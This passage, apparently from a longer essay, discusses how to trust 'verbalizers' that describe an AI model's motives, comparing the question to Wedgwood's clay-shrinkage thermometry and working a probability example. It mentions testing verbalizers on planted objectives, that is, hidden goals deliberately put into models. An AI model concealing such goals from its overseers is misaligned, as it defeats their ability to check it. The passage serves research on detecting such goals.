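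Thermometry has a similar case. According to NYU's notes, Regnault's comparisons reached only about 340°C, far below furnace temperatures. Josiah Wedgwood had measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics used other methods. Chang judges that each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was "their agreement with each other". If several verbalizers agreed about a motive, their agreement would provide the same kind of support, and less of it if they had similar training.

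Motives may be more like themes than like names or quotations, and verbalizers may be better at themes. This is a hypothesis about verbalizers, and checking more themes in the text wouldn't test it.

Suppose, for illustration, that Nina has checked so many claims about texts that she is certain 90% of them are correct. She gives a probability of 0.6 to the verbalizer being equally good on motives, and 0.4 to its being right about motives only 30% of the time. She should then expect a claim about a motive to be correct with probability

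$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.3=0.66.$$

Checking another thousand claims about texts would not change this figure, because both hypotheses predict the same results for texts. It would change if she tested the verbalizer on motives someone already knew, such as planted objectives. How much it should change would depend on how closely she thought those objectives resembled the motives she wanted to learn about.
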